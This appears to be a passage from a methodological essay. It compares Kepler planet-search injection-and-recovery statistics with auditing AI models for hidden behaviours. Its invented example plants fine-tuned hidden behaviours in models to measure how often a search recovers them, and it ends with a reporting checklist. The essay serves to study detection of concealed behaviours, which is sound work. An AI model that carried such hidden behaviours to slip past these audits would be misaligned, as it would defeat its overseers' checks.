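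The software misses planets whose dips are too shallow or too infrequent, so astronomers need to know how many it misses. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (Christiansen, 2013) defines the *completeness* of a sample as the fraction of discoverable planets that the search detected. Researchers measure it with an injection-and-recovery test, in which they add the dips of simulated planets to real telescope data, process the data as usual and count how many of those planets the software finds. Before such tests, researchers often had to assume a detection rate. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) found that the real rate was below the theoretical maximum but higher than some published estimates.

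*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for the final Kepler catalogue, with one simulated planet on each of 146,295 stars. The software recovered 45,281 of them, or 31%. This figure is a poor measure of the software's performance, because the team deliberately made many of the signals too weak to detect. The recovery curve is more useful, and it rises with signal strength before levelling off at 90% to 95% for strong signals. The plateau was about 97% for stars with little correlated noise and about 90% for stars with a lot of it.

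The overall recovery rate in the invented example also depends on the strengths chosen. The search recovered 45 of 80 plants, or 56%, but if the experimenter had used strengths of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and found all the stronger plants, the total would have been 74 of 80. Feliz, Maldonado Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) decline to give a single recovery rate for this reason in *NEMESIS*, a survey of small nearby stars with the TESS telescope. The Kepler plateau is also a reason to be cautious about the 20 out of 20 at strength 8. If the true rate were 95%, a perfect score would still occur 36% of the time.

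A recovery curve is useful only if the strengths of planted and natural targets are measured on the same scale. *The California-Kepler Survey. III* (2017) estimated the strength of each injected signal from the noise of its star. This gave a curve 15% to 25% lower than one based on the strengths measured by the Kepler software. An experimenter who measures the strength of her planted targets on one set of prompts therefore can't assume the curve applies to frequencies in everyday use.

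The Kepler team also had to choose between many plants and many repeats. Processing the raw pixels took a lot of computation, so the pixel-level test used one planet per star and gave an average over stars. In separate tests that needed less computation, the team injected about 600,000 signals into each of roughly 100 stars. These tests showed how individual stars differ from the average and helped to identify correlated noise as the cause. Repeated searches on a few planted models could supplement the 20 separate plants in the same way.

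### False alarms and surveys that find nothing

Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) measured false alarms in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* by searching data from which they had removed the planets. In one version they turned the brightness curves upside down, so real dips became bumps. In another they rearranged the years, so real transits no longer repeated regularly. Nearly everything the software found was therefore noise. For orbits shorter than 100 days, the automatic vetting kept over 85% of the simulated planets that the search had detected, and over 98% of the catalogue's candidates were not noise. For weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars, the figures were 76.7% and 50.5%.

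Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates*, then tested the corrections by making four catalogues from the same data, some with strict vetting and some with lenient vetting. The catalogues gave inconsistent numbers of planets per star when they corrected only for missed planets, but agreed when they also corrected for false alarms. An experimenter can run a similar check by applying a strict and a lenient recovery criterion to all her models and seeing whether both lead to the same conclusion.

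Some surveys find no planets at all. Schap, Dittmann and Lada (2026), in *Searching for Extragalactic Exoplanets*, searched 15,176 stars that probably came from another galaxy. They were looking for hot Jupiters, which are giant planets very close to their stars. If a share η of the stars have such a planet, and the survey would detect the one around star i with probability dᵢ, the chance of finding none is the product of

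1 − ηdᵢ

over all the stars. The probability dᵢ combines the recovery rate with the chance that the orbit is lined up so that transits are visible from Earth. The average recovery rate was only 14.48%, but the number of stars made up for it. The upper limit on η averaged 1.01% across the sizes and orbits they tested, at 68% confidence.

The formula also works for a collection of AI models. If the experimenter searches 50 models and finds nothing, a recovery rate of 70% gives a 95% upper bound of 8.3% on the share that have a behaviour of strength 4. If the search finds natural targets half as often as planted ones, the bound doubles to 16.6%.

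The survey also shows how easily a recovery test can leave out a step. Schap and colleagues inspected 1,968 candidate signals by eye and rejected nearly all of them, but their simulated planets went through only the automatic steps. If the inspectors would have rejected some real planets, the recovery rate is too high and the upper limit too low. Feliz and colleagues avoided this by automating every decision, so they could apply the same rules to real and simulated signals. An experimenter who checks her search output by hand should check the planted models the same way, without knowing which are planted.

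### Why planted planets are more trustworthy than planted behaviours

A simulated transit can be very close to a real one because physics determines what a transit looks like. A planet with radius R_p crossing a star with radius R_s blocks about (R_p/R_s)² of the star's light, and the size of the orbit determines how long the dip lasts. There is no such formula for how a hidden behaviour changes a network's weights.

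Adding a dip also leaves the noise in the data unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can damage a network or leave traces that make the planted target easier to find. Astronomers can add tens of thousands of dips because each takes so little computing, while each planted model has to be trained and checked.

Perhaps the greatest advantage is that astronomers can compare their predictions with real planets. The stars that Feliz and colleagues surveyed had 166 known planets or strong candidates within the range tested with injections. Based on the injection results, the survey should have recovered between 33 and 55 of them, depending on how one counts stars observed more than once. It recovered 27, or 49% to 82% of the prediction. Here too, natural targets were harder to find than planted ones, partly because every simulated planet crossed the middle of its star and every star chosen for injection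 was well separated from its neighbours.

The choice of stars had an even larger effect on the result. When Feliz and colleagues applied the average recovery rates from the injected stars to the whole survey, they estimated 9 to 10 times fewer planets per star than when they adjusted for each star's noise. The injected stars were brighter and less crowded than usual, so the search appeared more sensitive than it was. Planting behaviours only in a small, well-understood model could cause the same error in an audit of a larger one.

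Other differences between tests and real searches can also hide in an average:

- The Kepler software finds the strongest signal first, deletes the data around it and searches again. Zink, Christiansen and Hansen (2019), in *Accounting for Incompleteness due to Transit Multiplicity in Kepler Planet Occurrence Rates*, found that planets detected later suffered an extra loss of 5.5% for orbits under 200 days and 15.9% for longer ones. A model with two hidden behaviours could pose a similar problem.
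- *Detecting White Dwarf Exoplanets in the Roman Era* compares a search that has to work out when the transits occur with an idealised calculation that assumes the timing is known. The real search needed about three times as many transits (2026) to reach the same recovery rate. A test that gives the search any hint about the plant will overstate its recovery rate in the same way.

For hidden behaviours, the equivalent of the known planets would be a collection of natural behaviours that researchers had discovered by other means. Few such behaviours are available so far. Kane and colleagues tested their method on two and detected both, which supports a recovery rate of at least 22% on such cases. With a few dozen, experimenters could measure the factor that they had to guess.

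### What to report

An overclaimed version of the invented result would be: "Our search converged and found no hidden behaviour, so the model has none."

A corrected version reads, "A search of 50 runs of 20,000 steps found no hidden behaviour in the model. The same search recovered all 20 fine-tuned behaviours that appeared on 8% of the test prompts and 14 of 20 that appeared on 4%. This is good evidence against fine-tuned behaviours at the 8% frequency and moderate evidence at 4%. We have not measured how well the search finds behaviours that arise in ordinary training."

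The report should also contain:

- **Budget:** steps per run, number of runs, data, model size and tuning trials, for both the main and the planted searches
- **Seeds:** the seed of every run, including those that crashed
- **Final losses:** the full list, with the target quantity for each run
- **Doubling:** what changed when the budget doubled, and the smallest change the test could have detected
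- **Plants:** how many there were, how they were made, and their measured strengths
- **Recovery:** the number found at each strength, with intervals and the criterion for success
- **False alarms:** the number among the unplanted controls, here 0 of 20, with the upper limit of 13.9%
- **Resulting bound:** the recovery rate that the data support at each strength, here at least 86% at strength 8, and the prior behind any probability that the target exists
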